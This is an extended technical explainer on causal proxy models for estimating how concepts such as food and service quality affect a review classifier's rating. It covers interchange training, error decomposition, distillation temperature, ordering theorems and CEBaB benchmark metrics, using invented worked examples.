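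Six of the 32 possible interventions fail in this way. A single training update on one failing case corrected all six, and the network still answered the ordinary inputs correctly. The small contributions of 0.05 remained but no longer determined any answer.

During each update, the error signal travels back from the output and splits at the swapped units. One part adjusts the weights that processed the base run, and the other adjusts the weights that produced the recorded values in the source run. The network therefore learns to put the right information into the chosen units and to use it from there. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss reaches zero for all pairs of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that changing a variable in the program always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching units in the network.

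A network can give correct answers without having this structure. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they added recombined sentences to the training data, its answers were perfect, but it did badly when they swapped its internal values. With interchange training, it scored close to 100 per cent on both measures, provided the chosen units were in the middle layers or later.

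### The hidden-state proxy

No program gives the right rating for a review with better service, so Wu and colleagues use N's output on the approximate counterfactual as the target. The counterfactual loss becomes:

counterfactual loss = CE(N(x~), P[H ← H(s)](x))

H is the set of units reserved for the concept, s is the source review, and the brackets mean that P runs on x with H set to the values it takes on s. The source can be any training review with the desired value of the concept.

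For the "snobbish" pair, the source might be "The service was amazing and the food was alright." P processes this review first, and we then copy the values of P's service units into its run on "Great food, poor and very snobbish service". The target is N's output for "Great food, very good service", which is 4.37 stars in the invented numbers.

P's input still describes the service as snobbish, and the only trace of good service is in the swapped units. To come near the target, P must store the opinion of the service in those units when it processes the source. When it processes x, its later layers must read the opinion from the same units and ignore any trace of "snobbish" elsewhere.

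The food is only "alright" in the source but great in the target. If the service units also carried the opinion of the food, the swap would bring in the source's opinion and P's rating would be too low. That opinion varies from source to source, so P can keep the loss low across many sources only by keeping it out of the service units. Wu and colleagues note that the training signal would be purest if the source differed from x on all the other concepts, but they do not require this. The pressure to separate service from food is presumably weaker when good service and good food tend to occur together in the data.

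Training on matched reviews also includes pairs in which x~ is identical to x. The requested value is then the one the review already has, and the target is N(x). These pairs train P to keep its output unchanged when its service units are replaced with those from another review with the same opinion of the service.

The researcher decides which units to reserve. In BERT, each of the four concepts gets 192 of the 768 values in the layer 10 vector at the first position in the text, so together they fill the vector. RoBERTa uses layer 8. GPT-2 uses the vector at the last token in layer 12, which leaves only the final classifier above it. In the LSTM, each concept gets 64 of the 300 values that represent the whole review.

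Wu and colleagues chose these settings by trying every second layer and widths from 1 to 192. Deeper layers generally worked better, although for BERT and RoBERTa the last layer was slightly worse than the ones just before it. They suggest that the network benefits from having some layers left to process the swapped values. Wider slices also helped, with diminishing returns. They measured these results on the test set and used the best settings in their other experiments, which probably makes the hidden-state proxy look a little better than it would on fresh data.

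*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses interchange training on models that predict glucose levels in patients with type 1 diabetes, notes that different mappings between variables and units can yield different results.

### The probe loss

The hidden-state proxy has a third loss. For each concept, a small additional network, or probe, tries to predict the concept's label from the units reserved for it:

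probe loss = Σ_C CE(probe(H_C(x)), label of C)

The probe loss is an ordinary cross-entropy. Because its error signal also reaches P, training pushes P to store each label where the probe can read it. The mimic loss and the probe loss each have a weight of 1, and the counterfactual loss again has a weight of 3.

Storing a label does not guarantee that P uses it. Geiger and colleagues had tested this with images of four handwritten digits, in which the top left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A network trained with only the task and probe losses got 0 per cent right on combinations left out of the training data. Interchange training reached 94 per cent, and adding the probe loss to it raised this to 96. Wu and colleagues added the probe because of such results.

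### Reading one review both ways

With either version, the estimated effect is P's counterfactual output minus N(x). For example, x could be the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible", and the change could be "service to good". With the input-based proxy, we append the token for this change to x and run P once. With the hidden-state proxy, we pick a training review with good service, run P on it to get the values of the service units, and then run P on x with those values swapped in.

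The source could even be the review that calls the food "disgusting" and praises the "very friendly staff". That review made a poor approximate counterfactual because its comment about the food affected N's output. As a source, it contributes only its service units, so if training has worked, the comment about the food won't affect the proxy's output.

The table continues the invented example from the first section, in which the true effect was 1.23 stars.

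| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average stars | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(x) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.01 | |
| Input-based proxy | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 3.19 | +1.18 |
| Hidden-state proxy, first source | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 3.10 | +1.09 |
| Hidden-state proxy, second source | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 3.28 | +1.27 |

The hidden-state proxy's two estimates of the same effect differ because some source reviews praise the service more strongly than others, and because the service units may still carry some unrelated information. Wu and colleagues sample one source review for each estimate. Averaging over several would make the estimate more stable but would require more runs.

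Neither estimate uses P(x), P's output on the plain review. An explainer could therefore do without the mimic loss, and *MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) describes the input-based proxy with the counterfactual loss alone. The mimic loss is still useful for keeping P good enough at the original task to replace N.

The estimate subtracts one network's output from the other's, so it includes any general difference between P and N. If P rated every review 0.1 stars too high, the estimated effect would be 0.1 stars for a change that had no effect.

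### Which parts do the work

Wu and colleagues removed or altered parts of the hidden-state proxy and measured the error of each version on human-edited pairs. The error for one pair is the straight-line (L2) distance between two lists of five differences, those P estimates and those N actually produces. In the invented example, an explainer that always predicted no effect would have an error of 0.58, and the input-based proxy would have an error of 0.03.

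| Version | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hidden-state proxy | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Without the probe loss | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Without the interchange loss | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random initial weights | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Random source text when reading | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Source text chosen by the probe | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

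The probe loss makes little difference. Its gain of 0.02 appears for all four networks but is no larger than the variation between training runs. Removing the interchange loss hurts performance far more, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the proxy performs well mainly because of interchange training.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The interchange loss is the only one of the three that uses N's output on the approximate counterfactual, so removing it takes away both the training with swapped units and all the information about how N responds to a change. The input-based proxy gets that information without swapping anything, and its error for BERT is also 0.45. The accuracy of the estimates thus seems to come mostly from training on N(x~). Interchange training adds a known location for each concept inside P.

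Removing the interchange loss also made P's ordinary ratings worse, even though the mimic loss was still in place. Macro-F1, a score for correct ratings that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.69 to 0.60 for BERT and from 0.71 to 0.39 for RoBERTa. The rule for ending training may be responsible, because it selects the version of P with the best estimated effects. When no loss trains those effects, the selected version may be poor in other respects.

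The row for random initial weights is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues do not say whether they trained this version afterwards. Its macro-F1 for BERT was 0.08, roughly what a classifier would get by giving every review the same rating, so it had learned almost nothing. The result does not show how well a proxy could do if it were trained properly from random weights. An exact copy of N without any further training also failed, with an error of 0.80 for BERT.

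The last two rows change only how P is read. Choosing the source review at random, regardless of its opinion of the service, raises BERT's error from 0.45 to 0.70, which confirms that the content of the swapped units strongly affects P's answer. Choosing the source by the probe's predicted label works as well as choosing it by the human label, so the source reviews do not need human labels at this stage.

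### Explainers that predict the concepts first

S-Learner, a simpler design from research on estimating treatment effects, predicts the concepts and then predicts the rating from them. In Wu and colleagues' version, a fine-tuned BERT model predicts the value of each concept in the review. A logistic regression, trained to match N on the training texts, then maps the four values to N's output. To estimate the effect of service, the user changes its predicted value from negative to positive and takes the difference between the regression's two outputs.

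This design is easy to inspect, but it uses only the concept values. Two reviews with the same predicted values get the same estimated effect, even if one calls the service slow and the other describes a waiter throwing a plate. The design also learns from ordinary texts, in which food and service may correlate with unlabelled features such as price.

When Wu and colleagues added the human-edited reviews to S-Learner's training texts, its error for BERT fell from 0.74 to 0.73. S-Learner treated the edited reviews as separate examples, whereas a causal proxy learns from the connection between each edit and its original. Wu and colleagues take this small improvement as evidence that the proxies' advantage comes from the explicit counterfactual signal and not from the extra texts.

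Gao and Chen address missing concepts. Their explainer is a linear model of N's output that uses the labelled concepts and "pseudo-concepts", which it computes from the network's internal representation of the text. A projection removes from the pseudo-concepts everything that the labelled concepts can predict linearly, so they can stand in for features without labels. The user reads an effect by changing one labelled concept and leaving the text as it is. The method needs no counterfactual pairs, and with one or two of the four concepts hidden, its errors were close to those of the input-based proxy. However, it assumes that N's response to the concepts is linear. The projection also removes the part of a hidden concept that correlates with a labelled one, so the pseudo-concepts cannot correct for that part. For example, if price is hidden and expensive restaurants have better service, some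 of the effect of price could still end up in the estimate for service.

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, add a causal graph, so that one concept can influence another. Their explainer copies a classifier that outputs a single probability, such as the probability that a purchase is fraudulent. From the input it first computes one background value u for each concept. It then works through the graph in causal order and computes each concept from its background value and the concepts that point to it:

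ĉ_k = σ(b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ_j w_jk · logit(ĉ_j))

Here ĉ_k is the predicted probability that concept k is present, b_k is a constant, and w_jk is the strength of the arrow from concept j to concept k. The logit turns a probability into an unbounded score, and σ turns the total back into a probability. A similar formula without a background value gives the classifier's output.

The explainer is trained with three losses. One makes its output match the classifier's, another makes its concepts match their labels, and the third makes the background values independent of one another. The third loss uses a separate network that is trained to distinguish real combinations of background values from shuffled ones.

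To estimate an effect, the explainer keeps the background values for the input, cuts the arrows into the chosen concept, sets the concept to 1 or 0, and recomputes the output. The difference from the original output is the "total concept effect". The name is puzzling because Moreira and colleagues also say the other concept predictions stay fixed in this step, which, taken literally, gives the direct effect.

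DiConStruct needs no counterfactual pairs, but it does need concept labels and a graph, which can come from experts or from an algorithm that infers it from data. In tests on bird photographs and card payments, Moreira and colleagues measured how closely the explainer matched the classifier's ordinary outputs, how well it predicted the concepts, and how well it did the original task. These measures don't cover how the classifier responds when a concept changes. One variant receives the classifier's output as an input to improve the match, so its close match is weak evidence that the explainer has captured how the concepts affect the output.

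### Language models that predict their own changed answers

Since 2025, researchers have trained large language models to answer similar questions in words. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a final line such as "Hint: B", and recorded whether the hint changed its answer, and to what. They then trained a second copy of the model to predict this from the question and the hint. As with P and N, the second copy starts out identical to the original, whose weights stay fixed.

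On new questions, the trained copy got both parts of the prediction right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another company, scored 58.1 per cent after the same training, and untrained Qwen scored 8.9 per cent. Untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half of them. These results support starting a proxy from N's own weights. They are clearer evidence than the causal proxy paper's test with random weights, because both trained explainers here were working language models that received the same training.

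Li and colleagues also trained the explainers to predict the results of interventions inside the target. For example, they ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some internal values with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the most likely next word changed. Qwen's trained copy got both parts of the prediction right in 64.0 per cent of cases, and Llama's in 54.1 per cent. The hidden-state proxy also uses swapped internal values, but it swaps them inside P rather than the target, to represent a change in the text.

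These explainers differ from a causal proxy mainly in their training targets. Deleting "Hint: B" from a question leaves an exact text, and running the target model on it gives the exact answer. Nobody has to guess what a diner would have written, so the training data has no pair error. But the explainers address a narrower question, the effect of a given string of words rather than of a concept that a writer could have expressed in many ways. They also report only the most likely answer, whereas a causal proxy estimates the change in every rating's probability.

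Predicting a model's response to an altered input saves little when that input is available, because one can just run the model on it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges this. It trains models to give yes or no answers to claims about how their own behaviour would change, in order to measure how much they can learn from this kind of training. An improvement would be hard to interpret, because the training data comes from a much more capable model, and the target model may simply pick up some of the more capable model's ability.

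*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a separate model, the simulator, to predict the target model's answer to an altered question. The simulator takes as input the original question, the target's answer and explanation, and the altered question. An explanation is good if it makes this prediction possible. A causal proxy, by contrast, gives its user only the prediction, with no written reasons to check against other cases.

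A model that learns to explain itself can also change its behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model on explanations of its original behaviour, again about what would happen without some part of the input. It then compared the model's new explanations with its original and current behaviour. The explanations followed the current behaviour, even though the training examples described the original. The equivalent for a causal proxy would be a P whose counterfactual outputs fit P's own behaviour better than N's, although the owner's question about the review was about N.

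## How errors in the pairs reach the explanation

P is trained to predict N's output on the approximate counterfactual x~, but the user wants N's output on the true counterfactual x*. P can therefore be wrong because it fits its training pairs poorly, or because N's output on x~ differs from its output on x*. Simple algebra separates the two errors, and more training can remove only the first.

### Mimicry error and pair error

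The estimated effect is P(x, change) − N(x), and the true effect is N(x*) − N(x). Subtracting the true effect from the estimated effect cancels N(x) and leaves P(x, change) − N(x*).

Let A be the average of N(x~) over all the approximate counterfactuals that the same editors, or the same matching rule, would supply for this review and this change. Adding and subtracting A gives:

estimated effect − true effect = [P(x, change) − A] + [A − N(x*)]

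The first bracket is the mimicry error and the second is the average pair error. Wu and colleagues do not state this decomposition, but it follows exactly from their definitions. When N outputs five probabilities, the decomposition holds for each one.

More pairs from the same source, longer training or a larger network can at best bring P to A. Only better pairs can bring A closer to N(x*).

For example, suppose N outputs the probability that a review is favourable. If N(x) is 0.40 and N(x*) is 0.70, the true effect of good service is 0.30. When the editors have to make the service good, they tend to write that it was outstanding. N's output on their versions averages 0.80, so the average pair error is 0.10. A proxy that mimics N perfectly on these pairs outputs 0.80, so the estimated effect is 0.40, which is a third too large.

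The usual test would not reveal this error. Wu and colleagues score a proxy against N(x~) − N(x) on human-edited pairs that it has not seen. If the editors of those pairs also intensify, the reference effect is 0.40 too, and the proxy gets a perfect score. An explainer that reported the true effect of 0.30 would score worse, because its estimate is 0.10 below the reference. Toker and colleagues note more generally that the effects used as ground truth in CEBaB approximate effects that nobody observed.

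Each of the two errors can be positive or negative, so they can also cancel. The next table follows the example through training, assuming that N outputs exactly 0.80 for every edited version.

| Stage of training | P's output | Reported effect | Error measured on edited pairs | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Midway | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
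| Late | 0.72 | 0.32 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| Perfect mimicry | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Between the last two rows, the measured error falls to zero while the explanation gets worse. Stopping at 0.72 would have given a better explanation, but nobody could know that from the edited pairs. Wu and colleagues decide when to stop training by checking the proxy on a development set of human edits, so a bias shared by all the editors affects the training, the stopping point and the final score.

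In *The Causal Round Trip*, Wu, Wang and Li (2025) draw a similar distinction for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. To produce a counterfactual, such a model works backwards from the observed data to the noise that could have produced it, changes the cause, and runs forwards again. The usual backward step is approximate, so the model fails to return the original exactly even when nothing is changed. They treat this loss as a structural error that more data cannot fix, separate from the error of an imperfectly trained network. Their remedy is a backward step that exactly inverts the forward one. This remedy is not available for restaurant reviews, because the process by which a diner writes a review cannot be inverted.

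### Which errors average out

The errors in individual pairs vary around their average. For example, one editor's version might score 0.75 and another's 0.85. Ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when P outputs the average of its targets, so this variation slows learning but does not bias P. If single pairs typically differ from their average by 0.20, the mean of 100 independent pairs differs from it by about 0.02. Adding pairs does not reduce the average error itself, so an average error of 0.10 stays at 0.10.

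P's training data never contains 100 edits of one review with the same goal, and in CEBaB even two are rare. The averaging therefore has to happen across similar reviews, which it does to some extent because P processes them all with the same weights. It fails if P memorises individual pairs, because P then learns each editor's incidental changes along with the effect.

A systematic error can also average zero over a whole collection. Suppose editors overstate the change by 0.10 in short reviews and understate it by 0.10 in long ones. P takes the review as input, so its output can depend on length, and with enough data it will reproduce both errors. If the collection contains equal numbers of short and long reviews, the average effect will be correct even though every individual effect is wrong. For individual effects, an error in the pairs is harmless only if nothing in the review or the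 requested change predicts it.

RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, compares one rewrite with another, so an error shared by both cancels. A causal proxy subtracts N's output on the original, which does not contain the error, so the error remains in the explanation.

### What matched reviews teach

Matched reviews produce an error that is predictable from the text. The matching rule uses only the original review's labels, so for the change "service to good", all reviews with negative food, negative service and no other opinions get their partners from the same pool. The average N(x~) is therefore the same for all of them, namely N's average output over that pool.

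P receives the whole original review, but only its labels help predict how N will score a partner that the rule picked at random. The best P can do is identify the combination of labels and output N's average score for the pool. The counterfactual output then reflects nothing else that distinguishes the review from others with the same labels.

Two invented reviews show the damage. Both have the labels above, but one calls the food disgusting and the other calls it average.

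| | "Disgusting" food | "Average" food |
|---|---|---|
| N(x) | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| N(x*), with good service | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| True effect | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Pool average, which P learns | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reported effect | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Good service raises the second review's score more, because the food no longer keeps that score low. The proxy instead assigns the larger effect to the first review, because it subtracts each review's own N(x) from the same number. Among reviews with the same labels, it always assigns the largest effect to the one that N scored lowest. The average effect over the two reviews is 0.35 in both rows. With matched pairs, an explainer can therefore get the average right and still give the owner a wrong answer about a particular review.

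The hidden-state proxy has the same targets and therefore the same optimum, even though the swap leaves the rest of the review in place.

Real proxies only tend towards this result, because P starts with N's weights, which respond to the particulars of a text, and training stops before the fit is perfect. The pairs that Wu and colleagues add, in which x~ is the original itself, train P to keep the particulars, but only when the request changes nothing. In the other cases, how much of them P keeps depends on details of training that the loss does not control. A proxy that fits its matched pairs less closely may give better individual estimates.

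### How the smoothed loss distorts the average

Causal proxies train on the smoothed version of cross-entropy, with a temperature T of 2. Its optimum differs from that of ordinary cross-entropy, where P learns the average of its targets, as we have assumed so far.

The smoothing comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which trained small networks to copy large ones, including their small probabilities. Given a photograph of a BMW, a large network might assign a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the small network can learn from that difference. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the smoothed outputs of a larger network. The larger network made 67.

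Training smooths the outputs of both networks in the same way. Hinton and colleagues show that the error signal for each logit is proportional to the copy's smoothed probability minus the target's smoothed probability. If one input has several targets, the error signals cancel out when the copy's smoothed probability equals the average of the smoothed targets. After training, the copy runs at the normal temperature of 1, which undoes the smoothing, but the result is not the plain average of the unsmoothed targets.

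Suppose that for one review and one change, N gives half of the approximate counterfactuals a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.50. The plain average is 0.745. The smoothed loss leads P elsewhere:

1. Smoothing at T = 2 (square roots, rescaled) turns 0.99 into 0.909 and leaves 0.50 unchanged.
2. The average of 0.909 and 0.50 is 0.704, so this is P's best smoothed probability.
3. To undo the smoothing, we square the odds. The odds of 0.704 are about 2.38 to 1, and their square is about 5.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.85.

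P therefore outputs 0.85 instead of 0.745. If N(x) is 0.40, it reports an effect of 0.45 where the pairs show an average effect of 0.345. The distortion grows with the temperature:

| Temperature | P's best output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.893 |
| Very high | 0.909 |

The last row is the limit in which the loss amounts to matching logits, as Hinton and colleagues show. P then learns the average logit.

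With two possible outcomes, the distortion pulls P towards the more confident target. For example, targets of 0.01 and 0.50 lead P to 0.15 rather than to their average, 0.255. Targets that are equally confident in opposite directions, such as 0.99 and 0.01, cause no distortion.

Ordinary copying of a network and the mimic loss both avoid the problem because the large network always gives the same output for the same input, so there is nothing to average. The counterfactual loss does have this problem, since many texts can serve as x~ for the same review and change.

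The size of the distortion depends on how much N's outputs on those texts differ. With targets of 0.75 and 0.85, P outputs 0.803, almost exactly their average. People usually give similar ratings to two human edits of the same review with the same goal, so the distortion is probably small for edited pairs. It could be considerable for matched partners, which can range from a mild complaint about the food to a furious one.

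This distortion is part of the mimicry error in the decomposition, because it makes P differ from the average N(x~). More data will not remove it, but using a temperature of 1 in the counterfactual loss would, because ordinary cross-entropy is lowest at the plain average.

### The theorem that the order is always right

Errors in the pairs might distort the estimated sizes of the effects but leave their order intact. Gat and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to guarantee this. It states that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that could have generated the texts and for every pair of changes.

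For a given data set, the method in the theorem averages N's output on the approximate counterfactuals with the new value of a concept and subtracts the average for the old value. Gat and colleagues compare the order of the method's expected scores with the order of the population effects (CaCE), so the guarantee is about averages. It would hold for the two reviews with bad food because the proxy got the average effect right, even though it got the individual effects wrong.

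The proof is short, and the definition of an approximate counterfactual does most of the work. In their appendix, Gat and colleagues require that, whenever the concept actually changes value,

N(x~) = N(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

Here ε is the pair error, so the definition includes the assumption that pair errors average zero. Under that assumption, N's expected output on the approximate counterfactuals equals its expected output under the intervention. The method's expected score therefore equals the CaCE, so the expected scores are in the same order as the true effects.

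"Always" therefore covers every causal graph in which the data and the graph determine the effect, but it does not cover every way of producing x~. Editors who overstate the service by 0.10 on average do not produce approximate counterfactuals in the theorem's sense. Let b₁ and b₂ be the average errors that the pairs add to the effects of two changes. The expected difference between the two scores is then:

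(CaCE₁ − CaCE₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

If the first change has the larger true effect, the order reverses whenever b₂ − b₁ exceeds the gap between the true effects. Equal biases cancel, so the order stays the same if editors exaggerate every change by the same amount.

Gat and colleagues warn that relying on a single approximate counterfactual might bias the estimate, and they recommend generating several and averaging N's outputs on them. They explain that averaging reduces the variance of the error. However, it reduces a bias only if the counterfactuals do not share it, and counterfactuals from one language model often will.

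Their example shows how a shared bias can arise. A patient writes to an online doctor about a severe cough, a sore throat and a lost sense of taste, and a classifier estimates how likely various diseases are. A cough can cause a sore throat, so the total effect of a milder cough includes the effect of any resulting improvement in the throat. When they told GPT-4 to make the cough milder and mentioned that this could affect the throat, one version left the throat nearly as sore as before and another made it less sore.

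Suppose a milder cough lowers the probability of a disease by 0.20 if the throat stays sore and by 0.30 if it improves, and that the throat would really improve in 80 per cent of cases. The true average drop is 0.28. If GPT-4 describes the throat as improved in only half of its versions, the average drop tends to 0.25, and generating more versions doesn't correct the error. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may get such proportions wrong, and suggest weighting the versions by the correct probabilities, which would have to be known.

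The second half of the theorem is about "non-causal" methods, which use only the observed texts, N's outputs on them and the value of the concept under study. For any process that generates texts, Gat and colleagues construct a slightly different one, with a hidden common cause, and a new model to explain. The observed data are the same, but two of the effects have swapped order. A non-causal method gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

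This half of the theorem is also relevant to matched reviews. Gat and colleagues count matches as approximate counterfactuals, but matching only pairs texts that already exist. If the labels can be read from the texts, as CEBaB's labellers read them, matching uses the same information as a non-causal method. The two halves do not contradict each other, because a hidden common cause such as price makes the matches' average error nonzero, so they no longer fit the definition of approximate counterfactuals. But the person doing the matching cannot tell from the data whether such a cause exists, and so cannot tell which half applies.

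### How much error the order can absorb

A different guarantee does without the assumption of zero average error. Let e₁ and e₂ be the total errors of two estimated effects, each the sum of a mimicry error and an average pair error. The gap between the estimates equals the gap between the true effects plus e₁ − e₂. In the worst case, the errors push the estimates in opposite directions, so the order is safe whenever

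true effect₁ − true effect₂ > |e₁| + |e₂|

The condition works for individual reviews as well as for averages. It is sufficient but not necessary, as the last row of the next table shows. The table again uses the review with N(x) = 0.40, and the proxy mimics its pairs perfectly.

| | Food to good | Service to good | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.35 | 0.30 | Food |
| Restrained food edits (−0.02), intense service edits (+0.10) | 0.33 | 0.40 | Service |
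| Equally intense edits (+0.10 each) | 0.45 | 0.40 | Food |

In the second row, the errors add up to 0.12 and the true gap is 0.05, so the condition fails and the order flips. The editors could have caused these errors with ordinary edits, such as changing "average" food to "above average" and "terrible" service to "outstanding". If the true effect of food had been 0.45, with the same errors, the gap of 0.15 would have exceeded their sum, and the estimates of 0.43 and 0.40 would have been in the right order.

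Nobody knows the true gap for a real review, but the same reasoning works with the estimated gap. If two estimates differ by more than their errors could add up to, the true effects have the same order as the estimates. In CEBaB, the estimated average effects on BERT's rating are 1.90 stars for food and 1.42 for service. These estimates come from human edits, so they contain pair error. For service to have the larger true effect, that error would have to inflate the food estimate relative to the service estimate by more than 0.48 stars. That would be a large bias, so food probably does matter more to BERT.

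Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, prove a similar bound for models that classify or forecast time series, such as heart signals. Their explainer has an encoder, which turns a series into a small set of active concepts, and a decoder, which turns the concepts back into a series. To estimate an effect, it changes a concept, decodes the result, and compares the model's output on it with the output on the decoded original. There are two sources of error. One, ε_cf, limits how far the model's output on the decoded counterfactual is from the true counterfactual output, on average and ignoring signs. The other, ε_rec, comes from imperfect reconstruction of the original. The order of two average effects is safe if

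ε_cf + ε_rec < half the gap between the true effects

This is the margin condition with one limit for both errors. If each error is smaller than half the gap, their sum is smaller than the whole gap. A single limit is simpler but can be needlessly strict. For example, errors of 0.10 and 0.02 add up to 0.12, which is below a gap of 0.15, but the larger error exceeds half the gap, 0.075. Because the condition ignores the signs of the errors, it also counts random scatter that would cancel in an average effect. But the theorem does not need the errors to average zero, so it is a better guide to biased counterfactuals than the theorem of Gat and colleagues.

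Oublal and colleagues then measured the errors. Their cleanest test uses FreqShapes, a collection of artificial series with upward or downward spikes every 10 or 17 steps. A known program generates the series, so they could change the shape or frequency of the spikes directly and obtain the true effects. Across 200 such changes, the total error was 0.066 and half the gap was 0.142, so the condition held. The rank correlation between the true and estimated effects was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

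The correlation is high, but the condition cannot have held for every pair of changes, because the ordering would then have been perfect. It would also be impossible for every pair to meet the condition if the effects are changes in a probability. 200 effects at least 0.132 apart would span more than 26 units, and changes in a probability span at most two. The reported gap must therefore describe typical or selected pairs, and changes with nearly equal effects can still swap places in the ordering.

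Rankings of restaurant concepts have the same weakness. Gat and colleagues estimated the effects of 24 changes in CEBaB, six for each concept. If the effects on BERT's rating run from −1.90 to +1.90 stars, neighbours in the ranking are 0.17 stars apart on average. Errors of a tenth of a star in opposite directions would reverse the order of many neighbours, but they could not change the order of food and service.

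## What the tests on human-edited reviews show

The usual test of a causal proxy compares the effects it estimates with how N's output changes when people edit real reviews. Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB, a collection of 15,089 original and edited restaurant reviews, for this purpose.

### Who sees which reviews

CEBaB is split into a training set of 11,728 texts and development and test sets of just under 1,700 each. An original review and all its edits stay in the same set, so no explainer trains on another version of a test review. But the same person may have written edits for both the training and test sets. Abraham and colleagues accepted this to keep the test set large, and report that an editor's identity has negligible predictive power.

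The test reviews are also clearer than average. If fewer than three of the five workers agree on a label for a text, it goes into the training part with all its relatives. About 12 per cent of all texts have no majority for the star rating alone. The scores therefore apply to reviews that people read in much the same way, and a proxy might do worse on ambiguous ones.

There is also a smaller training set of 1,755 texts, one from each family of edits. Abraham and colleagues trained the classifiers on this set because a classifier that saw originals alongside their edits could learn the concepts' effects by comparing them. The explainers they tested did not use the edited training texts either, so proxies trained on human edits had a resource that these earlier explainers lacked.

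### One error, three distances

For each test pair, the reference effect is N(x~) − N(x), where x~ is the edited review. The explainer receives only x and the requested change. Its score, the ICaCE-Error, is the average distance between the two effects:

ICaCE-Error = average over pairs of Dist(N(x~) − N(x), estimated effect)

Lower is better. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. With a for the reference effect, b for the estimate and ‖a‖ for the length of a (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), they are:

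L2 = ‖a − b‖

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

NormDiff = | ‖a‖ − ‖b‖ |

The cosine distance depends only on direction. It is 0 for effects in the same direction, 1 for effects at right angles and 2 for opposite effects. NormDiff depends only on size, and L2 depends on both direction and size.

Suppose that better service shifts 0.40 of the probability from two stars to four, raising the average rating by 0.8 stars. The table shows the scores of five wrong estimates of this effect.

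| Estimate | Change in stars | L2 | Cosine | NormDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 moves from two stars to four | +0.4 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 moves from four stars to two | −0.8 | 1.13 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0.57 | undefined | 0.57 |
| 0.40 moves from two stars to five | +1.2 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.40 moves from two stars to one | −0.4 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first estimate is half as large as it should be but gets a perfect cosine score. The second has the effect backwards but gets a perfect NormDiff. L2 penalises both, but it gives the same score to the last three estimates even though their errors are very different.

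The last two rows tie on all three distances, although one overstates the benefit of good service and the other gives it a harmful effect. This happens because the formulas treat the five ratings as unordered categories, so putting probability on five stars instead of four is penalized as much as putting it on one star instead of four. A restaurant owner who reads the effects in stars could therefore rate two explainers quite differently from how the benchmark scores them.

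### The scores of the proxies

Wu and colleagues trained both kinds of proxy for four classifiers. The table gives the L2 errors on the test pairs. "Matched" and "human" refer to the pairs that each explainer learned from.

| Explainer | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | none | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner | matched | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
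| GPT-3 rewrites | matched | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Input-based proxy | matched | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state proxy | matched | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| S-Learner | human | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3 rewrites | human | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Input-based proxy | human | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Hidden-state proxy | human | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

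For BERT, the input-based proxy's error is 15 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method when it uses matched pairs, and 39 per cent lower when it uses human-edited pairs. The 15 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, because the matched pairs come from the same 1,755 texts that the earlier methods could use. The larger improvement is partly due to thousands of paid edits.

Both proxies beat the best earlier result by a large margin on L2 and cosine distance. Wu and colleagues write that this holds in every setting, but on NormDiff the hidden-state proxy for RoBERTa with matched pairs only ties the best earlier score, at 0.45. The "best earlier method" is a composite that takes the best score for each classifier and distance. For BERT, its three scores come from three different methods.

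The two proxies are about equally accurate. With human pairs, their L2 errors differ by at most 0.02, while the hidden-state proxy's error varies by up to 0.04 between training runs.

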